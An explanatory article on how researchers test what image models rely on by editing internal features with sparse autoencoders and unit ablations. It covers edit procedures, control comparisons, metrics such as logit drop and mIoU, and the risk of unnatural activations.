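# Testing what image models rely on by editing their internal features

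## What does it mean to test an image model by changing one of its features?

An image model is a neural network that works on pictures. It may name the main object in a photograph, mark out the regions of a scene, describe the scene in words or generate a new image. One way to explain such a model is to change something inside it and compare the output before and after. Suppose a model labels a photograph "blue jay", and someone proposes that the label depends on the bird's blue feathers. A researcher can test this by suppressing whatever represents blue feathers inside the network, without changing the photograph. Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, ran this test with a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to rewrite a model's internal activity as a sum of a few directions from a large learned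 dictionary. They compare the procedure to a geneticist's knockout experiment.

The comparison with genetics is good, except that geneticists know fairly well what a gene is. Researchers are less sure what counts as "blue feathers" inside a network, or what they can conclude when editing that feature changes the model's label or leaves it unchanged.

### From pixels to an output

Many recent experiments use vision transformers, which Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues introduced in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020). The model first cuts the image into small squares. An image of 224 × 224 pixels with 16-pixel squares gives 14 × 14 = 196 of them; in general the number is $N = HW/P^2$ for an image of $H \times W$ pixels and squares of side $P$. A learned linear map turns the pixel values of each square into a vector, 768 numbers long in the base version, and the model adds a second learned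 vector that marks the square's position. The result is a patch token. The model also puts one extra vector at the front of the sequence, the [CLS] token, which has the same starting value for every image:

$$z_0 = [x_{\text{class}};\; x^1E;\; x^2E;\; \dots;\; x^NE] + E_{\text{pos}}$$

Here $x^i$ holds the pixels of square $i$, $E$ is the linear map, $x_{\text{class}}$ is the starting [CLS] vector, and $E_{\text{pos}}$ holds the position vectors.

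The tokens then pass through a stack of layers, 12 in the base version. In each layer, an operation called attention mixes information among all the tokens, and a small network then processes each token separately. The vectors at a given layer are the model's activations there. The [CLS] token starts with no information about the picture and collects it from the patch tokens through the layers. The patch tokens change too, so by the later layers the token for a square of sky can hold information about the bird next to it. *Do VLMs Have Bad Eyes?* (2025) suggests that vision transformers often use background tokens to gather and process information.

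A task head turns the final activations into an output, and it can be very simple. To identify bird species, Stevens and colleagues trained a single linear layer on the [CLS] token. The score for species $k$ is $s_k = w_k \cdot z + b_k$, where $z$ is the [CLS] vector and $w_k$ and $b_k$ are learned for that species. The predicted label is the species with the highest of the 200 scores. For segmentation, which assigns a class such as "sand" or "sky" to every part of an image, they applied one linear layer to each patch token separately. The model they used for segmentation divides the image into a 16 × 16 grid, so the head produces 256 labels, which form a coarse map.

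The effect of an edit depends on where the head takes its input. If a researcher subtracts an amount $a$ of a direction $d$ from the vector that enters a linear head, the score of class $k$ changes by $-a\,(w_k \cdot d)$, where $w_k$ is the weight vector for that class. The change is large if $w_k$ points along $d$ and zero if the two are perpendicular. If the head reads only the [CLS] token, an edit to the patch tokens in an earlier layer can change a bird label only through attention, as the [CLS] token picks up information from the altered patches. A segmentation head reads the patch tokens themselves, so the same edit changes the map at roughly the positions of the edited patches.

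### Units and features

A unit is a single channel or neuron of the trained network. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues named units by measuring how much their responses overlapped with known concepts. They took images whose regions were labelled with concepts such as objects, parts and textures, and marked where each unit responded strongly. They then scored each concept by dividing the area it shared with the unit's response by the total area covered by either. In a network trained only to recognise kinds of places, one unit matched lamps and another matched heads.

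A feature is a direction in the model's activations, with a strength on each image. Researchers usually assume that an activation vector $h$ is roughly a weighted sum of such directions, $h \approx f_1w_1 + f_2w_2 + \dots$, where $w_i$ is the direction of feature $i$ and $f_i$ is its strength on the image. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) state this assumption formally in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*. A unit is a single coordinate of $h$.

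The distinction between features and units matters because not every feature lies along the axis of one unit. Some units respond to several unrelated things. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) calls these units polysemantic and gives the example of a neuron that responds to two types of animal face and to car bodies.

A unit could respond to more than one feature for two geometric reasons. The layer may hold more features than it has dimensions, so some of their directions must overlap, which is called superposition. Or the features may be separate but not aligned with individual units. Take a layer with two units and two features, "cat" along (0.71, 0.71) and "car" along (0.71, −0.71). The directions are perpendicular, so the features don't interfere with each other, yet both units respond to both features. Switching off the first unit on a picture of a cat changes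 the activations from (0.71, 0.71) to (0, 0.71). This reduces the strength along the "cat" direction from 1 to 0.5, but it also changes the strength along the "car" direction from 0 to −0.5.

Researchers disagree about how much this happens in real image models. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) reports that in InceptionV1, an early image classifier, polysemantic neurons become more common with depth. It suggests superposition as a natural explanation, because high-level features such as floppy ears are rare and can share space with little interference. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argued that the field had misread the evidence, including some that Cammarata had helped produce. The paper attributes the problem to InceptionV1's architecture and reports that after ordinary improvements to it, with the same model size and data, 99 to 100% of the neurons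 in the last layer are easy to interpret. If this holds for other image models, removing a unit is a cleaner experiment than the cat-and-car arithmetic suggests.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) makes a related point about language models. A neuron may fire on several unrelated inputs, but it contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. Which inputs activate a unit and how it affects the output are therefore separate questions.

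### Heat maps and example images

A heat map colours an image by importance. A simple kind computes, for each pixel, how much the class score would change if the pixel's value changed slightly. On the blue jay photograph, the map might highlight the wing, which suggests that the label depends more on the wing than on the branch. But the wing is blue, black-barred, feathery and wing-shaped, and the map could look the same whichever of these properties mattered. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, add that each map covers a single picture, so drawing a conclusion about a whole class means looking through many maps. They also cite work in which networks with randomised weights gave maps similar to those of the trained network, which makes it doubtful that the maps accurately show what the network learned in training.

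The other common form of evidence is a set of top-activating images, the pictures in a large collection on which the feature is strongest. If they all show blue plumage, "blue feathers" is a reasonable name for the feature. The name is still a guess, because the pictures may also share a perch, a pose or a blurred green background. *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026) describes such explanations as based on correlated visual evidence. It instead gives the model a blank white image, adds the feature artificially and has a language model describe the result.

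Even a correct name for a feature doesn't show that the network uses it. A network could compute a clean "blue feathers" direction in one layer that no later layer uses, and the example images would look just as convincing. A causal claim therefore requires changing the feature and measuring what happens. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) makes this point about vision models, and *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) makes it about language models.

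### Two earlier ways to link concepts to predictions

Kim and colleagues wanted analysts to be able to ask about a concept of their own choosing. For "striped", an analyst collects a few dozen pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures, runs both through the network, and trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations at one layer. The direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary is the concept activation vector, $v$. The method, TCAV for short (testing with concept activation vectors), then takes the derivative of a class score along that direction:

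$$S = \lim_{\epsilon \to 0} \frac{s_k(h + \epsilon v) - s_k(h)}{\epsilon}$$

The TCAV score is the share of a class's images, such as zebra pictures, for which $S$ is positive. Even an arbitrary set of pictures yields a vector, so Kim and colleagues repeat the training against different random pictures, typically 500 times, and discard concepts whose scores do not differ reliably from 0.5.

Stevens and colleagues class TCAV as correlational, which seems a little harsh because a derivative measures the effect of an edit, though an infinitesimal one. But TCAV cannot test the effect of removing a feature. If the model's zebra score has levelled off, it may hardly change with slightly more stripe and still collapse with no stripes at all. The TCAV score also counts only the sign of each derivative, so it doesn't distinguish a strong influence from a negligible one.

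Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, built the concepts into the model instead. Their bird classifier first predicts 112 named attributes, such as wing colour and beak shape, and then predicts the species from those values alone, which guarantees that the prediction depends on them. A user can overwrite "wing colour" and see how the prediction changes. But the method requires training a new model on images labelled with the concepts, so it cannot test an existing classifier. The attribute names may also be misleading. Margeloiu (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, found that the learned concepts did not correspond to anything meaningful in the image.

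Koh and colleagues note that they edit the model's predicted concept, not the concept in reality. Their example is swelling, which may accompany arthritis without causing it. A model can still use swelling to grade arthritis, so editing its swelling value can change the grade. That change would be evidence about the model, not about joints. Likewise, the effects of editing "blue feathers" are evidence only about the model.

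### Necessity, sufficiency, selectivity and reliance

A feature is necessary for an output if removing the feature removes the output. If a model labels a picture "zebra" but switches to "horse" when its "stripes" feature is removed, that feature was necessary for the "zebra" label on that picture. A feature is sufficient for an output if adding the feature produces the output. If a model labels a picture of a plain mug "mug" but switches to "hot drink" when its "steam" feature is turned up, that feature was sufficient for the "hot drink" label on that picture. *Regional Explanations via Causal Sufficiency and Necessity* (2026), which deals with changes to a model's input, also defines both terms by the behaviour of one fixed, trained model.

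Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, distinguish activations that are "necessary to maintain" a behaviour from those that are "sufficient to restore" it, and point out that neither property implies the other. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) measures how often each property holds in a model that answers questions about pictures. It uses only examples that the model answers wrongly when given a plain grey image. The necessity test replaces selected parts of the original picture's activations with their grey-image counterparts to see if the answer breaks. The sufficiency test restores the original activations in the selected parts to see if the correct answer returns. The paper separately reports the share of examples that pass both tests.

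Selectivity is how much an edit changes the intended output compared with other outputs. Suppose a model describes a photograph as "a dog on a red sofa". An edit to the "red" feature is selective if the description becomes "a dog on a sofa", and unselective if the dog disappears too. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) measures selectivity in a toy network by comparing the drop in the targeted feature's output with the average change in the outputs of all the other features.

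Reliance is the model's ordinary use of a feature on unedited images. For example, a model relies on yellow to recognise school buses if yellow is part of how it arrives at the label "school bus" for a normal street photograph. Reliance is usually what people want to know about, and it is the hardest of the four to establish.

Even if strengthening a feature is sufficient to produce a label, the model may not rely on that feature when it labels ordinary images. For example, a model might recognise fire engines by their ladders and shape, but also have a "flames" feature. Greatly strengthening that feature makes the model label almost any lorry "fire engine". But most photographs of fire engines contain no flames, so the feature has zero strength on them and contributes nothing to the label.

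A model can rely on a feature that fails a necessity test. Suppose a model adds up evidence for "stop sign", 1.2 from the colour red and 1.5 from the letters, and gives the label whenever the total exceeds 1. Removing red leaves 1.5 and removing the letters leaves 1.2, so the label changes only when both are removed, even though the model uses both cues. The score would show the reliance here, because it falls from 2.7 to 1.5 when red is removed, which is a good reason to record scores as well as labels.

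Scores don't always show what a model relies on. Heimersheim and Nanda describe a circuit that works like an OR gate, in which either of two parts is enough for the full output. Removing one part changes nothing, so a test that removes one part at a time misses both, while a test that restores one part at a time finds both. In an AND gate, which needs both parts, the removal test finds both and the restoration test misses both. They also discuss backup parts in language models, which become active only after another part has failed and in one study made up for about 70% of the lost effect. So if the stop sign keeps its label after red is removed, the model may never have used red, it may have used both red and the letters, or it may have used the letters only because red was gone.

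Shi and colleagues grade claims about features on six levels, with reliance near the top. At the first level, the activations encode the feature. At the second, a decoder of a stated kind can recover the feature's value accurately. At the third, a method has found the feature's actual direction. At the fourth, a reconstruction can replace the activations without changing the model's behaviour. At the fifth, editing the feature changes the output through the claimed pathway. At the sixth, the explanation predicts the results of edits it was not fitted to. The blue jay test aims at the fifth level, and a changed label meets that level only if the edit changed it through the blue of the feathers and not through a side effect.

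Researchers have tried such edits on four kinds of task, and both the hypothesis and the thing to measure vary with the task.

| Task | Example of a hypothesis | Output measured |
|---|---|---|
| Classification | The label "blue jay" depends on blue feathers | The class scores, and which label comes first |
| Segmentation | The "sand" feature affects the sandy regions and nothing else | The label of each patch, inside and outside the sand |
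| Image description | The feature stands for the visual property in its name | The words a language model produces from the edited activations, for a real picture or a blank one |
| Image generation | These units produce the trees in the picture | The area that trees cover in the new picture, and any change elsewhere |

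## How is a feature edited inside a model, and what comparisons make the edit a test?

For all four tasks, a researcher changes the activations at one layer, then runs the remaining layers and the task head on the changed activations. The hard part is changing one feature without changing the others. Most recent experiments use a sparse autoencoder (SAE) for this.

### The sparse autoencoder

An SAE has two halves. The encoder turns an activation vector into a long list of feature strengths, most of them zero, and the decoder turns that list back into an approximation of the vector. Stevens and colleagues use this version:

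$$f = \text{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Here $x$ is the activation vector of one patch, which has $d$ numbers; $f$ is the list of $n$ feature strengths; and $\hat{x}$ is the reconstruction. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so no strength is negative. Row $k$ of the matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$ sets what feature $k$ responds to, and column $k$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is that feature's decoder direction, $w_k$. The vectors $b_{\text{enc}}$ and $b_{\text{dec}}$ are learned offsets. In the bird and segmentation experiments, $d$ is 768 and $n$ is 24,576, so there are 32 features per dimension.

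Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert f \rVert_1$$

The term $\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2$ penalises poor reconstruction. The term $\lVert f \rVert_1$ is the sum of the feature strengths, and $\lambda$ sets how hard training pushes them towards zero. Stevens and colleagues train on 100 million patch vectors and rescale every decoder direction to length one after each update, so a feature of strength 2 adds a vector of length 2. Without the rescaling, the SAE could halve the strengths and double the lengths of the directions, which would lower the sparsity penalty but leave the SAE no sparser.

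Many SAEs work on rescaled activations, so an edit has the wrong size unless it is converted back to the model's own units. In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, Li (2026) subtracts the average token and divides by a number $\alpha$ before encoding, so a feature's contribution in the model's units is $\alpha f_k w_k$.

Nothing in the loss refers to the model's output, so even a well-trained SAE can contain features that the model never uses.

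### The edit in six steps

Stevens and colleagues edit a feature as follows:

1. Encode $x$ to get the strengths $f$, and decode them to get the reconstruction $\hat{x}$.
2. Record the reconstruction error, $e = x - \hat{x}$.
3. Change one strength from $f_k$ to a new value $f_k'$.
4. Decode the changed list to get $\hat{x}'$.
5. Add the error back: $x' = \hat{x}' + e$.
6. Run the rest of the model on $x'$ and compare the output with the output for $x$.

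Most of this cancels. Substituting the error into step 5 gives

$$x' = x + (\hat{x}' - \hat{x}) = x + W_{\text{dec}}(f' - f) = x + (f_k' - f_k)\,w_k$$

The offset $b_{\text{dec}}$ and every feature except the edited one drop out, so the procedure amounts to adding the decoder direction, multiplied by the change in strength, to the original vector. *From Activation to Intervention* (Gu, Beattie and colleagues, 2026) derives the same result for an edit that multiplies the strength by a factor $\gamma$, which moves the vector by $(\gamma - 1) f_k w_k$.

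Step 5 adds the SAE's reconstruction error back, so an edit that changes no feature's strength returns exactly $x$. Without this step, the later layers would receive a vector that differs from $x$ by both the edit and the reconstruction error, and the error can be the larger of the two. The trained SAEs in Li's three main settings left between 4.5% and 10.5% of the layer's variance unexplained, with an average of 76 to 552 features active on each token. If the active features shared the explained variance evenly, each would account for roughly 0.2% to 1.3% of the total, much less than the error.

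Step 5 also has a drawback. If the SAE captured only part of the model's representation of blue, the rest is in the error, and adding the error back restores it. If the label then stays the same after the edit, the reason may only be that the SAE missed some of the blue.

### A worked example

Take an activation vector with three numbers, $x = (3, 4, 1)$. A feature has decoder direction $w = (0.6, 0.8, 0)$, which has length one, and its strength on this image is 2. Suppressing it to 0 gives

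$$x' = (3, 4, 1) + (0 - 2)(0.6, 0.8, 0) = (1.8, 2.4, 1)$$

A linear head scores two classes, A and B, with weights (1, 1, 0) for A and (0, 0, 5) for B. Before the edit, A scores 3 + 4 = 7 and B scores 5, so the head predicts A. After the edit, A scores 4.2 and B still scores 5, so the prediction changes to B.

The edited vector still points partly along $w$. The projection of $x$ onto $w$ is 3 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.8 = 5, and the edit lowers it to 3. In the SAE's decomposition of $x$, this feature contributes only 2 of the 5, and the rest comes from other features, the offset or the error. Suppressing a feature removes only that feature's contribution, which may be less than the vector's full component along the feature's direction.

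A control edit checks whether any edit of length 2 would have flipped the prediction. If another feature also has strength 2, with direction (0.8, −0.6, 0), suppressing it gives (1.4, 5.2, 1). A then scores 6.6 and B scores 5, so the prediction stays at A. This supports the idea that the original edit's direction mattered, not just its size. But suppressing a third feature with strength 2 and direction (0, 0, −1) would give (3, 4, 3), which raises B to 15 and flips the prediction too. Since the result can depend on which control is chosen, a test needs several.

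### Four operations that share a name

Papers use "manipulation", "steering" and "intervention" for at least four different operations. The table shows each one applied to the vector above. For the swap, the replacement concept has direction (0, 0, 1).

| Operation | Edited vector | A | B | Hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set the strength to 0 | (1.8, 2.4, 1) | 4.2 | 5 | The output needs this feature |
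| Push it below 0, here to −2 | (0.6, 0.8, 1) | 1.4 | 5 | The output responds to the opposite of the feature |
| Amplify it, here to 6 | (5.4, 7.2, 1) | 12.6 | 5 | More of the feature produces more of the output |
| Swap its direction for another's | (0, 0, 6) | 0 | 30 | The model uses the two directions in the same way for two concepts |

Li chose to suppress features to zero because this leaves no edit strength to tune. Zero is also an ordinary value for an SAE feature, since most features are at zero on most patches, but it is less ordinary for a unit. *The Hydra Effect* (2023), a paper on language models, compares four ways of removing a component's activity: replacing it with zero, its average, noise, or its value on another input. It describes zero as typically outside the range a network sees in training, and favors values from other inputs because those values occurred naturally.

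The SAE's encoder can never produce a negative strength, but pushing a feature below zero can still be informative. If a direction distinguishes dense spots from sparse ones, its negative side may mean "sparse". But a prediction that flips only at −2 is not evidence that the output needed the feature. If B had scored 3 in the example, setting the feature to zero would have left A ahead at 4.2, and only the push to −2 would have flipped the prediction. The online demos accompanying the paper by Stevens and colleagues let readers try such edits on bird and scene photographs, and the segmentation interface can move strengths in both directions. The paper describes the blue jay edit as reducing or suppressing the feature but doesn't give the final strength, which makes it harder to say which hypothesis the edit tested.

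Amplification tests sufficiency most directly on an image where the feature is absent. The feature's strength is zero there, so multiplying it has no effect and the researcher has to set a value. In *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) did this with CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. They replaced a feature's strength on every patch with a fixed number and went as high as 150, above which the output stopped changing. *Beyond Interpretability* (2025) instead amplifies features that are already active, to improve CLIP's classifications. It reports that this can do harm when the SAE reconstructs the images poorly, and switches the edit off in those cases.

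For the swap, Savietto, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models*, worked with models that answer questions about pictures in words. They didn't use an SAE. One of their methods finds a direction for "red" by averaging the tokens of images that contain red shapes and subtracting the overall average. They then change every image token $h$ to

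$$h' = h - (h \cdot v_A)\,v_A + (h \cdot v_A)\,v_B$$

where $v_A$ and $v_B$ are the directions of the old and new concepts, each of length one. Each token receives as much of "blue" as it had of "red", so there is again no strength to choose. The formula removes the whole projection, which is why the swap in the table takes away 5 where suppression took away 2. It removes "red" completely only if the two directions are perpendicular. If their cosine is 0.5, the added blue brings back half of the red.

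### One patch or all patches

A feature has a separate strength in every patch, so an edit must also specify which patches to change. Stevens and colleagues suppress "sand" in all patches, including those over sea and sky. They then pass the edited vectors through the last layer of DINOv2, a vision transformer trained on images without captions, and then through the segmentation head. Suppressing a feature everywhere has no effect on patches where its strength is already zero, whereas setting a fixed high strength everywhere, as Joseph and colleagues do, changes every patch.

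An edit at one patch tests only whether the model needs the feature at that patch. If neighbouring patches contain the same information, later layers can still use it there. The measured effect also depends on how the task head combines patches. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* studies a convolutional network that averages 49 image locations before it classifies, so a change at one location reaches the classifier at about 1/49 of its size. Suppressing a feature at its strongest location lowered the correct class's score by 0.007 on average, compared with 0.098 when it was suppressed at all 49. Part of that difference results from the averaging and is little evidence of what the network uses.

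Gu and colleagues edit the smallest set of patches that holds at least 80% of the feature's total strength, with a minimum of four patches, to avoid changing parts of the image where the feature hardly appears. But restricting the edit this way also builds in some of the selectivity that an experiment might want to measure. If the edit changes only a bird's patches, an unchanged background is weaker evidence of selectivity than it would be after an edit to all patches.

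A feature can be switched on by patches other than the ones where it is strong. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (2025) found such non-local features in CLIP. The paper started from a blank image and put patches back, and a feature regained its strength faster when patches were ordered by their estimated causal effect on it than when they were ordered by how strong it was in each patch. An edit confined to the visible object can therefore miss information about it that the model holds elsewhere.

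### Comparisons

One control is to edit a random feature equally strongly. The aircraft study suppressed a randomly chosen SAE feature, which is a weak control because an SAE usually leaves most features at zero, and suppressing one of those changes nothing. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) has a better design, though for language models. It pairs each tested feature with five random features of similar strength from the same SAE, and measures all of them at the same positions and on the same output. Editing the tested features did more damage than editing the controls, even among the weakest quarter, so strength alone did not explain the difference.

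Two edits can be matched for strength in several ways. In *Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes* (2026), Zhang, Liu and colleagues edited groups of grammatical features in language models so that, for example, "are" overtook "is" as the next word. They then rebuilt each edit from the same directions but computed the feature strengths differently. In one experiment, the original edits made 175 such switches. Eleven of these disappeared when the researchers scaled the rebuilt edits to the same length as the originals, but all 175 remained when they scaled them to cause the same overall change in the model's output.

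For a control edit in an image model, matching the length of the feature edit seems the better default, because it tests whether editing along one direction has more effect than an equally long edit along another. Matching the overall change in output instead tests whether the named feature's edit puts more of that change where the hypothesis predicts. The lengths also have to match in each patch. A "sand" edit concentrated in 40 patches and a control spread thinly over 256 can have the same total length but be very different experiments.

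Another control is a random dictionary, an SAE whose decoder directions stay at their random starting values while the rest of it learns. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), SAEs of this kind scored 0.56 on a test of causal editing in a language model, against 0.72 for fully trained SAEs, so an editing score of 0.6 would be only slightly above the control. This control gave a much clearer result in Li's vision experiments, which tested whether a feature in one SAE has a counterpart with the same effect in another. No pair that involved a random dictionary passed.

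The aircraft study ran the model on the SAE's reconstruction with no feature changed, without adding the error back, and measured each suppression against that baseline. This separates the feature's effect from the SAE's distortion. But the reconstruction differs slightly from the vector the model produced, and a later nonlinear layer may respond differently to it.

The reconstruction is worth testing even when the edit adds the error back. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2024) tested reconstructions in GPT-2 Small, a language model, on sentences that the model must complete with the right person's name. One test replaced activations with their reconstructions to see whether performance survived. Another kept the error and replaced the reconstruction with its average. If the model still performs well with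 the reconstruction alone and fails with the error alone, the SAE has captured the information needed for the task. If not, the lack of an effect from suppressing one of its features is hard to interpret.

Testing several edit strengths shows how much of the feature must be removed to change the prediction. In the worked example, removing an amount $a$ of the feature changes A's lead over B to $2 - 1.4a$, so the prediction flips once $a$ exceeds about 1.43, when the remaining strength is below 0.57. A single edit to zero would show only that the prediction flips. Testing several strengths also shows whether the output changes steadily, as one would expect if the head used the feature in a simple way, or jumps at an extreme value that no photograph produces.

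Another comparison checks that outputs unrelated to the edit stay the same. Savietto and colleagues apply a strict version of this check to pictures with several coloured shapes. After a swap from "red square" to "blue triangle", the model must report the blue triangle, stop reporting the red square and still report a third shape correctly. Makelov and colleagues treat an edit as less impressive if it changes many features or is large, because one can always get the desired output by replacing the whole activation vector with one from another input.

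### Measuring the change

Researchers call a raw class score a logit. For class $y$, with score $s_y$, the logit drop is $s_y(x) - s_y(x')$. The margin is the class's lead over its closest rival:

$$m(x) = s_y(x) - \max_{c \neq y} s_c(x)$$

The flip rate is the share of images whose top class changes. In the worked example, the logit drop is 2.8 and the margin falls from 2 to −0.8, so the top class changes. For the control along (0.8, −0.6, 0), the logit drop is 0.4 and the margin falls only to 1.6, so the top class stays the same.

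Each measure has a limitation. If an edit lowers every class's score by 2.8, the logit drop is large, but the prediction and the probabilities don't change. The margin avoids this problem because it doesn't change either. The flip rate depends on how confident the model was before the edit, because a 2.8 drop in margin flips an image with a margin of 2 but not one with a margin of 3. The choice of class $y$ also matters. The aircraft study uses the correct class for its logit drop and margin, but for an image the model misclassified, the class it originally predicted is more informative about what the model relied on.

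Joseph and colleagues needed a measure without a fixed target class, so they used CLIP to compute a probability distribution over thousands of words and recorded how each word's probability changed under an edit. Their steerability score is based on the squares of these changes, so it is higher when the effect is concentrated on fewer words. A feature that spreads its effect evenly over $n$ words scores about $1/n$. The score doesn't account for what the words mean, so a feature that promotes "carrot" and "organization" equally scores the same as one that promotes two synonyms equally.

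For segmentation, the usual measure compares two maps class by class. The intersection over union of class $c$ is

$$\text{IoU}_c = \frac{\text{area labelled } c \text{ in both maps}}{\text{area labelled } c \text{ in at least one map}}$$

and mean intersection over union (mIoU) is its average over the classes. *DINOv3* (2025) uses it as the standard measure for linear segmentation heads on frozen models. The change in mIoU is its value after the edit minus its value before.

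mIoU alone is badly suited to measuring a selective edit. If suppressing "sand" lowers the IoU of sand from 0.6 to 0 and affects no other class, mIoU over the 151 classes in Stevens and colleagues' head falls by 0.6/151, or about 0.004. A successful edit would therefore look almost the same as a useless one. It makes more sense to report the target class's IoU separately and use the average over the other classes to measure side effects.

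Pixel accuracy, the share of pixels labeled correctly, is a useful addition to mIoU because it gives large regions more weight. The two measures can rank models differently. In *One2multi Learning* (2026), the model with the highest mIoU, 46.52%, did not have the highest pixel accuracy.

Scores such as mIoU normally compare a model's segmentation map with human labels. In the head in the sand experiment, mIoU was only 35.1% on the validation images, so an edit could raise the score by accidentally correcting a mistake. Comparing the edited map with the model's own unedited map avoids this problem and is closer to the experiment's question.

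### Activations that no image would produce

An edit can do well on all of these comparisons and still mislead if it creates activations that the model never produces on its own. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) found that three common kinds of intervention shift activations away from those the model normally produces. One of the three is replacing activations with their SAE reconstructions, which is another reason to add the reconstruction error back.

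An edited vector can be unnatural even if each of its values comes from a real input. Suppose a layer's natural vectors fill a circle of radius $r$. Combining the horizontal coordinate of the rightmost point with the vertical coordinate of the topmost point gives a point $r\sqrt{2}$ from the centre, outside the circle.

If the later layers don't respond to the unusual part, it doesn't change the output. Grant and colleagues built a toy network to show the harmful case, in which they do respond. The network has three hidden units and predicts class A if any of them is active. Natural A inputs activate only the first two units, and natural B inputs activate none. The edit adds the average difference between the classes, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), to a B vector, (0, 0, 1, 0), which gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). The network now predicts A, as intended, but the prediction comes entirely from the third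 unit, which adds the first two numbers and subtracts the other two. That unit's value is 0.5 here but never rises above zero on a natural input, so the edit produced the expected answer through a mechanism the network doesn't normally use.

In an extension of the same example, an edit that looks harmless in one context changes the prediction to a third class in another context. Testing on a few similar photographs could miss this.

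Grant and colleagues suggest that researchers report how far the edited activations lie from natural ones, repeat the edit in varied contexts and check whether it activates units that are otherwise inactive. They also suggest moving the edited vector back to the nearest mixture of natural vectors. In the toy network, this gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), which makes the third unit inactive and removes the prediction of A. For methods that learn which directions to edit, they add a training penalty that pulls edited vectors towards the average of natural vectors with the intended properties. In a synthetic task, the penalty reduced the measured distance to natural activations from 0.032 to 0.007 and left the edits as accurate as before. They caution that a smaller distance lowers the risk of hidden routes but does not rule them out.

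Of the four operations, very strong amplification is the most likely to produce unnatural activations. Many of the features that Joseph and colleagues amplified had diffuse effects or none, and the paper lists unnatural activations as one possible reason. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) objects more broadly that steering can set activations to values that no input produces, and that an analysis must use values taken from other inputs to uncover how the network reasons. For the blue jay, that would mean giving the "blue feathers" feature the strength it has in a photograph of a grey bird. In many such photographs that strength will be zero, so the edit is the same as suppression. Even then, the edited vector describes a bird with a blue jay's crest and markings but no blue, and it is worth checking whether any real photograph produces a similar vector.

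## What happens to a classifier when single units are removed?

Today's SAE edits developed from a simpler experiment in which researchers switch off one unit of a trained classifier and measure how much worse the classifier performs. Three papers from 2018 to 2020 make up most of the experiment's history, and their findings initially conflicted on whether single units mattered at all.

### Class-selective units and overall performance

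Researchers had often presented units that respond mainly to one class as evidence of what a network had learned. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested whether such units matter more than others. They defined a unit's class selectivity as

$$\frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{-\max}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{-\max}}$$

where $\mu_{\max}$ is the unit's average activity on the class that excites it most and $\mu_{-\max}$ is its average activity on all the other classes. A unit that averages 3 on bedrooms and 1 on everything else scores 0.5, and a unit that is active for only one class scores 1. This is a property of the unit's responses and has nothing to do with the selectivity of an edit.

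They removed units one at a time from three networks: a small one for handwritten digits, an 11-layer convolutional network for CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes), and a 50-layer network for ImageNet (1,000 classes). In the convolutional networks, a unit was a whole channel, which they held at zero everywhere in the image. They measured the damage as the change in loss on test images from all classes combined.

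A unit's class selectivity hardly predicted how much damage removing it did. In the digit network, the rank correlation between selectivity and damage was 0.095. In the CIFAR-10 network it was −0.428, so removing more selective units tended to do less damage, but nearly all of this correlation came from the early layers, and the later layers showed none. In the ImageNet network, selective units were also no more important than others. Morcos and colleagues concluded that highly class-selective units might even harm performance, and that studying a network by focusing on them might be misleading. They also cautioned that they had measured selectivity for classes, not for features.

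They set removed units to zero after finding that setting each unit to its average value did more damage in the CIFAR-10 network. This is some evidence against the worry that zero is an unusual value for a unit. The likely reason is that these units pass through a ReLU, so a selective unit is already at or near zero on most images.

### Damage to particular classes

Zhou, Sun and colleagues replied within months in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018). They trained two convolutional networks, AlexNet and ResNet18, on ImageNet and on Places, a collection of photographs of 365 kinds of scenes. They removed a unit by setting its weights and bias to zero, then measured accuracy overall and for each class.

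One unit in AlexNet's last convolutional layer responded to beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy on Places from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy on "youth hostel" fell by 23 points and on "bedroom" by 15. Removing a unit that responded to waterfalls lowered accuracy on "waterfall" by 50 points. For more than half of the units in that layer, removing the unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points, but no single removal lowered overall accuracy by more than 1 point.

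The worst result among 365 classes will look bad partly by chance, so these figures need a control. Zhou and colleagues rotated the layer's activations at random, set one coordinate to zero and rotated them back, which removes a random direction instead of a unit. This did less damage to the worst-hit class than removing a unit did. If class information lay along arbitrary directions, removing a unit should do no more damage than removing a random direction, so the result is also evidence that the units of these networks are special directions.

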